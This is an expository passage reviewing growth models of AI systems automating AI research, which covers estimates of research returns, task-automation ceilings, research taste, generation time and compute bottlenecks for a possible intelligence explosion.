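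These findings leave little doubt that β is above zero almost everywhere. They are much weaker evidence on whether r is above 1, since research productivity can fall quickly in a field either because β is high or because the field has expanded its research so much that it has gone through much of its stock of ideas. Bloom and colleagues separated the two by estimating β for each field. They assumed no duplication, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β. The last column of the table gives the resulting values of r.

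| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Computer chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, have the lowest β of all. Their density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which gives a β of about 0.2 (7 divided by 35). Research productivity fell fast because the industry added so many researchers, which it did because better chips were worth the expense.

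At the other extreme, returns can be so weak that progress practically stops. If AI software had the same r as the US economy and no duplication, each doubling would take 5.3 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, the fifth would take 65 years.

Neither comparison transfers directly to AI, because r depends on the units of A. The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling A doubles the amount of research the system can do. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip may add much less research than that. If it took five such doublings to double the research a chip could support, the r of 5 for chips would become 1. Corn yields have no such link to research. Forethought deals with the problem by defining one doubling of AI's abilities as an improvement that adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

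Research productivity may also have fallen for reasons other than a shortage of easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on research that defends their market position. The blog Nintil criticises the Moore's law case because Intel's spending drives some versions of the result and firms may have become worse at research. If bloated organisations explain part of the decline, the estimates of β are too high, and a workforce of AI systems might avoid the problem, though it could have organisational problems of its own.

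### Estimates of r for software

Software is a closer comparison, because making a program more efficient lets the same chips run more copies of it. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every year and cumulative research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought cites estimates of this kind from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The estimate of r is about 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for computer vision, which includes recognising objects in photographs. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. If these estimates are right, a self-improvement loop with the returns of chess programming would slow down, and one with the returns of computer vision would probably accelerate.

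For AI more broadly, Eth and Davidson start with the speed of software progress. Epoch estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A separate, informal analysis found that the price of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. The first figure excludes improvements developers make after initial training, and the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months. They compare this with growth in the number of human researchers and estimate that r is between 1 and 4, but lower that to between about 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Tadepalli's later estimate for efficiency alone, 1.07, is also close to the threshold.

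All of these numbers could be badly wrong, starting with research effort. Nobody has a good count of the people who improve AI software. Forethought infers from conference attendance that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, but most do not work on the most advanced systems, and the small group that does may have grown at a very different rate. With efficiency doubling every six months, r is 1 if cumulative effort also doubles every six months, and 4 if it doubles every two years. Disagreement about whom to count could therefore account for all of Eth and Davidson's first range.

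Even with a perfect count, the rate of software progress is uncertain. Epoch's 95% confidence interval for the eight-month figure runs from 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled once a year, that interval alone would put r between 0.9 and 2.4. Measures of efficiency also miss many of the changes that made AI more useful, such as training a model to follow instructions. Including those would raise r, though nobody knows by how much.

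Growth in compute causes a different problem. The researchers who improved AI software also had far more chips to experiment with each year, so an estimate based on headcount attributes the chips' contribution to people. Suppose efficiency doubles twice a year, the number of researchers doubles once a year, and compute for experiments doubles twice a year. Counting only people, r is 2. If people and compute matter equally, total research input doubles 1.5 times a year, so each doubling of input yields 1.33 doublings of efficiency. But in a loop with fixed hardware, only the labour half of the input can grow, which leaves an effective r of 0.67. The same history therefore implies acceleration if only people are counted, but a slowdown if compute is given equal weight. The right weight for compute depends on how far experiments limit research, which is disputed.

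Estimates of r also depend on the field studied. Eth and Davidson cite a broad survey of computer algorithms in which close to half of the algorithm families saw almost no efficiency gains over several decades when applied to very large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubling times of under a year. People tend to study fields that have made progress, so published estimates of r may overrepresent those fields. Language models are the obvious field to use for forecasting AI research, but they have a short history, and the next important method may not resemble them.

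The estimates are mainly useful for ruling out some values of r. If r were as low for AI software as it is for corn, it would be hard to explain how efficiency doubled every few months unless the number of researchers had grown implausibly fast. The estimates can't settle whether r is above or below 1.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the view that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this view rests on unsupported assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defences do not justify those assumptions.

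*Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five reasons for doubt. The first is that exponential or faster growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim, so people should give it very low credence until somebody provides many excellent reasons for it. Another is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad also stresses bottlenecks, since one part of a process that cannot speed up may hold back all the others.

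The claim that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to establish his conclusion. Jones's equation includes this effect as β and still allows acceleration whenever the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. A critic of runaway growth has to show that β is larger than λ, and the record of falling research productivity does not show that. The strongest evidence for this part of his case would be a reliable estimate of r below 1 for AI research, but existing estimates fall both above and below 1.

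His point about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that very long runs of exponential growth do happen. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Forethought adds that the costs of transistors and solar panels fell along a regular curve for decades, as cumulative production grew by several orders of magnitude. These examples make it more believable that β can stay roughly constant over a long stretch, as the model requires. But these industries kept adding people and money from outside, so none of them is an example of a process that supplied its own growing workforce.

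Estimates of r straddle 1, so it is not extraordinary to claim that r is above 1 when AI first takes over AI research. Claiming that r stays above 1 for ten or twenty doublings is much bolder, because a small rise in β would be enough to end the acceleration. In the accelerating case from earlier, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If β rises by 0.05 after each doubling, the doublings get shorter until the third, the fourth takes as long as the third, and each one after that takes longer than the last. Thorstad is right to ask for evidence that β would not rise in this way, and so far there is very little.

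Even then, the ten doublings would take only about 11 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times at a constant rate. If the first took a month, the software would be a thousand times as efficient within a year. Someone who accepts Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration could therefore still expect a very large change, depending on how fast progress was when AI took over the research.

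That change would not necessarily make AI "orders of magnitude more intelligent", because A in these models measures how many AI workers a given set of chips can run. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since a thousandfold rise in A means a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could spend part of its effort on becoming more intelligent instead. That would help only if the AI could build more intelligent systems, and the equation has no term for whether it could.

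## Models that separate cheaper AI from more capable AI

Tadepalli objects that the growth models above treat research labour as a single total, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Radford's work equals that of 1,000 first-year computer science students (an invented figure), then under these models 1,001 students can do better than he did. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research.

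Under the same assumption, a company can make up for a model's lack of ability by running more copies of it. If that worked, poor ideas would not be a concern in a fast system, because enough poor researchers would be as good as a few excellent ones.

### Research as many tasks

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, such as choosing an experiment, writing the code for it and interpreting the result. The automated share, α, is the fraction of these tasks that AI can do, while people can do all of them. A capability improvement raises α, and an efficiency improvement increases the amount of work that one unit of compute does on the automated tasks.

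The supply of AI labour, X, is efficiency multiplied by the amount of compute, and Tadepalli measures it in researcher-equivalents. If X is ten times the number of human researchers, L, AI can do ten times as much work as they can, but only on the automated tasks.

How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. If σ is 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra work on one is useless without matching work on the rest. If σ is 1 or more, enough work on the automated tasks can raise total output without limit, however little effort people put into the others. Tadepalli assumes σ lies between 0 and 1.

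As AI labour grows, people leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot rise above this ceiling:

ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L also stands for what the human researchers would produce without AI. The simplest case is σ = 0. If AI can do half the tasks, all the people move to the other half, each of those tasks gets twice as much human effort, and output doubles. If AI can do 90%, output rises tenfold.

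With Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times human output when α is 50% and about 370 times when α is 90%. The ceiling is higher here because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere. For example, a team that can run far more experiments may need less thought about each one.

Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI automation by Epoch, and such values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies. He considers values from 0 to 0.83, which put the ceiling between 2 and 59 times human output when α is 50%.

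### Why each kind of improvement fails alone

When AI labour is finite, output is below the ceiling:

output = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula applies until α reaches X/(L + X). Past that point, people and AI share the automated tasks and output is L + X. The table uses the formula with σ = 0.61 to show research output as a multiple of what people would produce alone.

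| AI labour per human researcher | α = 50% | α = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

Suppose efficiency improves but capability does not, and α stays at 50%. Raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 researcher-equivalents per person lifts output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect: the tasks whose productivity does not rise come to dominate total cost and hold back overall growth. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so once research output stops growing, progress keeps slowing.

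Now suppose that capability improves but efficiency does not, and AI labour stays at 10 per person. Raising α from 50% to 90% lifts output from 4.3 to 11. Further automation cannot raise output above that, because people and AI together supply only 11 times as much labour as the people did alone. Automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly. With a workforce of fixed size, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, even if most of that workforce is AI.

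More capable AI could fail to sustain progress because capability here means only how many of the tasks AI can do, not how well it does them.

Tadepalli therefore replaces the single r of the earlier models with two numbers. He lets efficiency grow as A^η, where A is the level of AI technology, and lets the human-only share of tasks shrink as A^(−μ), so the ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). With λ for duplication and β for idea difficulty, as before, the two numbers are:

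efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns correspond to the earlier r, and the capability returns count doublings of the ceiling instead of efficiency. With hardware and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one determines how sharply it accelerates.

This condition is about the long run, so a loop that fails it can still speed up for a while, as the large differences between entries in the table suggest. The condition also depends on people always having something left to do. If AI could do every task, the ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency returns would matter, as in the models that start from full automation.

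### From METR's time horizon to the automated share

Tadepalli needs to know how fast α has been growing to estimate the capability returns. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only totals. He therefore uses METR's time horizon measure.

METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. By METR's figures, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025.

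Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. He also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. His best estimate is 60%. If 40% of research hours were spent on tasks beyond the horizon today, one doubling would leave 16% and the next about 6%.

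Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, which on its own would have doubled the horizon about every 285 days. He estimates that even at this slower rate, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human-only share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold.

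The 60% figure is shaky. It comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which a lot of research lacks.

A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty when the task calls for judgement. A senior researcher might need five minutes to decide which of two projects to drop, and an AI that can write code for a whole day might still choose badly. Time horizons could therefore overstate how much of research AI can do, and the tasks they miss could include those that determine whether its ideas are good.

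### The calibration

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by combining four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. These imply that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year, while staff numbers at the leading AI companies double about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Taken at face value, these estimates satisfy both conditions for acceleration, though the efficiency estimate only narrowly meets its condition.

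Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a random combination of inputs. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% it was the other way round. In the remaining 7%, neither improved fast enough.

The 49% is the share of Tadepalli's simulations that produced an intelligence explosion when he drew the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and other reasonable ranges would give other percentages. For example, half the weight in his efficiency estimate goes to a single source, which uses the prices of openly available models to infer how much less compute they need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. His estimate of the efficiency returns would be 1.36 using only that source and 0.78 without it.

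The other sources also disagree widely. One attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes that work better at larger scale, and finds only a 2.6-fold gain independent of scale. That low figure matters because growing scale would not be guaranteed in a self-improvement loop running on fixed hardware.

Tadepalli is more confident in another result, that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of simulations. He also calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

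But this result depends on the time-horizon method. If each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and σ is 0 instead of 0.61, the capability returns fall to about 0.5 and capability becomes the bottleneck. Tadepalli also counts only the chips that run AI workers as compute, not the chips needed for experiments. A shortage of experiment chips could hold back progress even if both of his conditions were met.

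### Where the quality of ideas goes

Tadepalli counts AI getting better at a task it can already do as an efficiency improvement, which matters especially for the objection about bad ideas. Suppose AI already chooses which experiments to run, and a new version chooses so well that twice as many of them succeed. In the model, α stays the same, and the new version is equivalent to the old one running at half the cost.

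So the problem of the students and Radford remains within each task, where enough mediocre work can still replace excellent work. Tadepalli acknowledges this and argues that the assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That seems right for writing test code, but the assumption is hardest to believe for tasks like choosing a research direction.

Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) help explain why. Two of the researchers thought AI could easily generate many ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad. One participant said research ideas have a "long tail", with most being mediocre and a few extremely valuable. If so, a large team that cannot recognise the valuable ideas may spend nearly all its time on mediocre ones.

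Tadepalli's efficiency data can't fill this gap either. It tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed score on tests such as science questions and image recognition, so it could miss a large improvement in choosing experiments. His model therefore doesn't isolate the quality of ideas, and he says it leaves out an explosion driven by research taste better than any human's.

### Ideas that AI cannot reach

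A model by two METR researchers makes some ideas unreachable for a given AI, however many copies are looking for them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research problem to a tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach every apple, though slowly. AI agents pick faster but can reach only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is:

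apples left = h e^(−a−b) + (1 − h) e^(−b)

Here *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, *a* is the amount of searching by agents, and *b* is the amount by people. More searching by agents can bring the first term close to zero, but it has no effect on the second.

Suppose an agent can reach 40% of the apples on a tree and each month picks half of the reachable apples that remain. A person working alone on an identical tree picks 10% of all the remaining apples each month. After one month, the agent has picked 20% of its tree and the person 10%. The person overtakes the agent during the fifth month, and after six months the agent has picked 39% and the person 47%. Adding a second agent would speed up the picking, but the two agents together could never pick more than 40%.

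This is why Cunningham and Shetty say that one agent can be worth one person even though two agents are not worth two people. On what they call a very loose reading, agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere in the same essay they say about a month.

Cunningham and Shetty draw part of their evidence from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors invented a training method that cut the time by 21% and was later used to train much larger models. Two changes that Cunningham and Shetty credit to AI used standard programming tricks and saved about 1% each.

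In most growth models, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress as it makes the discoveries that have just come within its reach, and then people continue at their old rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to be smoother, because companies release models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

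They also consider agents that work on AI research itself, where the apples each generation picks make the next one taller. As with the compiler that optimises itself, growth is self-reinforcing only if each gain leads to a larger one. Here that requires enough apples just above the agents' current reach.

An AI could therefore stall while plenty of good ideas remain, like Yudkowsky's climber hanging below the next rung. Progress still stops only at a ceiling, but the ceiling can be a limit on what this kind of AI can find. People could then restart the process by finding some of the harder ideas themselves.

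Cunningham and Shetty describe the self-improving version of the model as a proof of concept. They assume that each generation has enough agents to pick every apple within reach, and nobody knows how densely the apples grow. Tadepalli points out that assuming plentiful agents ignores efficiency, which he found to be the more likely bottleneck.

### The claim that insight is serial

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a different kind of limit on parallel work. It models a project as many small decisions. AI can handle the routine ones, but it cannot guess what a person wants in the novel ones, so the person has to tell it. People also have to check the results and correct mistakes. If a fixed share of decisions is novel, a project twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size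 of the project.

The model resembles Amdahl's law from computing, which describes how much faster a program runs when many processors share the work. If a tenth of the program must run one step at a time, adding processors can't make the whole program more than ten times as fast. Tadepalli's ceiling is also ten times when AI can do 90% of tasks and σ is 0.

Liang then applies the idea to self-improvement. Routine work such as tuning settings and optimising code can run in parallel, but Liang argues that new architectures and theories come from a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the one before. On this view, a faster AI would get through the chain sooner, but more copies of the same AI would not. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of insights in under four days. This almost reverses the usual point about speed, because running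 the same mind faster becomes the main way to accelerate discovery.

The argument is weaker than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests. Liang admits that the link between project size and human effort follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper's simulations only illustrate those assumptions. The model also describes people communicating their wishes to an AI. To apply it to self-improvement, Liang replaces the human effort with the AI's own thinking, but the original derivation doesn't show that this thinking must be serial.

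Even when each insight depends on the previous one, there can also be a lot of room for parallel work on each. If finding the next insight requires trying about 100 unpromising approaches, ten copies of an AI trying different ones could find it in roughly a tenth of the time. Copies would stop helping only if the delay came from understanding the last result, or if none of them could think of the right approach. Liang does not estimate how often either is true.

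### A model in which research taste improves

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, treats the quality of AI's research decisions as a separate variable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model in which AI first automates coding and then gradually develops better research taste, which here includes skill at learning from experiments. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which an AI company can run experiments. Doubling taste doubles the average progress from each experiment.

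More AI coders can speed up experiments, but with a fixed supply of chips the benefit soon runs out. Research taste is then the main thing left to improve. The group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, similarly said that without better selection of experiments, research would hit "sharply diminishing returns". *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes the passage.

In this model, better taste alone can sustain acceleration if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity". Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes ideas 1.4 times as hard to find, while the rate of experiments stays the same. If each doubling also makes the AI's taste 1.5 times as good, the growth rate rises by about 7% per doubling. If taste becomes only 1.3 times as good, the growth rate falls by about 7% per doubling.

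Of these models, this one is the clearest answer to the objection about bad ideas. With parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, taste improves fast enough to sustain acceleration in 38% of simulations. Like Tadepalli's 49%, this figure depends on the chosen inputs. Even in those simulations, the acceleration would end as taste approached its upper limit.

Most of the model's assumptions about taste are not based on direct measurement. It assumes that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. It places AI on the same scale and uses AI's progress on various other measures to estimate how fast it climbs. A survey with 12 responses gave some support for the shape of the scale within the human range, but beyond that range the forecasters are extrapolating. Without an upper limit, the scale implies that an AI nine standard deviations above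 the median researcher would have about 50 times the median's taste, and nobody knows whether this is possible.

Cunningham and Shetty instead criticize the AI Futures model for still describing the state of AI software with a single number, which doesn't distinguish easy ideas that AI has already used up from deep ones it has yet to reach. They doubt that the AI Futures model could reproduce the bursts of progress in their own model.

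The forecasters acknowledge that only some of their parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The time the model predicts between fully automated coding and superintelligence is very sensitive to the parameter for how quickly AI's taste improves.

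## How long one round takes

In most growth models, an improvement to AI software helps with further research as soon as someone finds it. At a real company, an idea that works in March may not help until the autumn, once engineers have built it into a new model. The speed of a self-improvement loop therefore depends on how long each round takes, called its generation time, as well as on the gain per round. The limits on shortening rounds are very different from the limits on gaining more in each one.

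### Rounds that keep getting shorter

Thirteen years before Yudkowsky's similar scenario appeared on the Extropians list, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out what could happen if each round of improvement took less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. As in Yudkowsky's scenario, the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

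Suppose, for illustration, that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds still take 3.75 years. After that there are four rounds a year, and speed grows exponentially, rising 16-fold every year. The three-month minimum prevents speed from becoming infinite, but it only modestly delays the point at which computers are a thousand times as fast. Ten doublings take 5.25 years instead of just under four.

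The original, more detailed model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. How soon the model reached infinity then depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, it took a little under five years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the 11-year case.

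The roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much feedback this kind of result requires in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that knowledge makes computers faster. At first he let every new piece of knowledge multiply their speed, but he decided this was too optimistic because new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes more computation to search. Even if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, it still becomes infinite at a finite date. If it grows in direct proportion to knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he also found curves between these two, which grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

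### Ord's two conditions

Solomonoff and Moravec used continuous equations, while Ord divides the process into separate rounds and asks when a system's ability could pass every finite level by some fixed date. He proves that this requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an unlimited one.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many rounds fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, then ability on that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds fit in but their gains have a finite total, ability never passes that total. If infinitely many rounds fit in and their gains add up without limit, ability passes every level before that date. The table shows the theorem applied to invented cases.

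| Length of successive rounds, in years | What successive rounds do to ability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on | Multiply it by 2 each time | Exponential growth |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on | Multiply it by 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on | Faster than exponential, never infinite |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on | Multiply it by 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on | Faster than exponential, never infinite |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on | Add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on | Infinite after two years |
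| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on | Add 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on | Total gain never exceeds 2 |

In the third row, the rounds keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their total length to have a limit. In the fourth row, each round achieves less than the one before, yet ability still becomes infinite, only because the rounds speed up so much. In theory, then, enough speed can make up for shrinking gains. But the total gain in that row passes 5 only in the 83rd round, which would last less than a billionth of a second, too short to train or test anything.

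Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would normally be faster than exponential but never reach infinity. In the continuous model, any value of r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. With rounds of fixed length, the same returns still produce acceleration, but there is no such date. Ord points out that if an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on forever, it would still be finite at every date. An observer might still mistake this growth for a path to infinity.

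A minimum generation time can also end the acceleration. If every round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth speeds up only while the rounds are getting shorter. Ord describes a sequence in which progress starts at the rate human researchers can manage, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into much faster exponential growth, and finally levels off near some ceiling. Someone watching the second stage might see several years of acceleration without knowing how soon it would end. Progress would still be fast after that, since at ten times the human rate, ten years of progress would take one. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter they could get.

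### What the models measure

Ord also calls the labour explosion in the standard models an "efficiency explosion", and he sees the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion as an important gap. Such a model would require a scale of intelligence, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Most measure what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

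People who agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent could still disagree about what numbers to assign them. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is roughly exponential on the basic measure.

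Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, if a system's accuracy at some kind of task reaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

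### Training runs

A new model can't contribute to research until its training finishes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimated that training a leading model takes about three months and that major releases come one to two years apart.

Suppose a company spends nine months finding improvements and then three months training a model that includes them. Forethought's central estimate is that software has to double in efficiency about five times before fully automated research goes twice as fast. Those five doublings cut the research to four and a half months, but training still takes three months if the company uses all the savings to make its model more capable. The company can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the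 same chips. The whole round then takes half as long after six doublings instead of five, so training slows the acceleration by about 20%.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden change, in which AI takes over all the research and software progress becomes about ten times as fast when the most recent training run is still long. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software becomes infinitely good.

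| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. These figures are more useful for comparing the columns than as forecasts, because the model lets retraining speed up without limit. Ord's theorem implies that any minimum length for a training run would rule out reaching infinity, and he expects such a minimum. The six-doubling calculation has a similar weakness because it works only if engineers can keep spreading the training over enough chips at once.

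Some improvements need no retraining, such as better instructions for the model, better tools, or cheaper ways of running it. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds. Ord doubts that such quick rounds would get far on their own, because they leave the model unchanged and would soon use up the available gains.

### Experiments that need a lot of compute

Before training a model, a company has to test the ideas that go into it, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast it can run those tests. Suppose a round needs ten successful ideas and the chips can run 100 experiments a month. If one idea in ten works, testing takes a month. If only one in fifty works, testing takes five months, even if AI writes every proposal instantly. Adding AI researchers doesn't shorten the testing, and may lengthen it, because they need chips to run on too. Cunningham and colleagues list compute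 for running AI researchers and compute for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks.

How serious this is depends on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments. Economists would measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and compute rather than between tasks. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum speed for research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that a σ of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, would limit progress to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers there were and however clever. Other economic estimates of the limit range from 2 to 100 times the current speed. But these estimates come from industries where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, and AI could increase research labour by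 many orders of magnitude.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies themselves. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices, because if compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee.

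When they measured compute as a number of calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means researchers and compute easily replace each other. They then measured it as a number of experiments close in size to the largest models of the time, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

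The two results disagree because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was while the largest models come to need 100 times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is priced per calculation, they were moving towards the cheaper input, which suggests that it can replace staff. If it is priced per large experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

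Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That ratio comes from a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated prices differently. That is below the threshold of 1, though too close to distinguish from it.

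The choice affects whether progress can accelerate. If σ is above 1, that depends on r, as in the simpler models. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, sustained acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Some forecasters assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly for simplicity, and acknowledges that this rules out acceleration from software alone.

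### Ways to need less compute

Researchers may not need large experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't allow more of them because the largest models grow too. Forethought replies that the number of these experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If they had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

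That is a strong reply only if people could have found and used the ideas behind the progress without the growth in scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, because it attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Bigger training runs may therefore have kept measured progress going by making old ideas more valuable, and small experiments could underrate such ideas.

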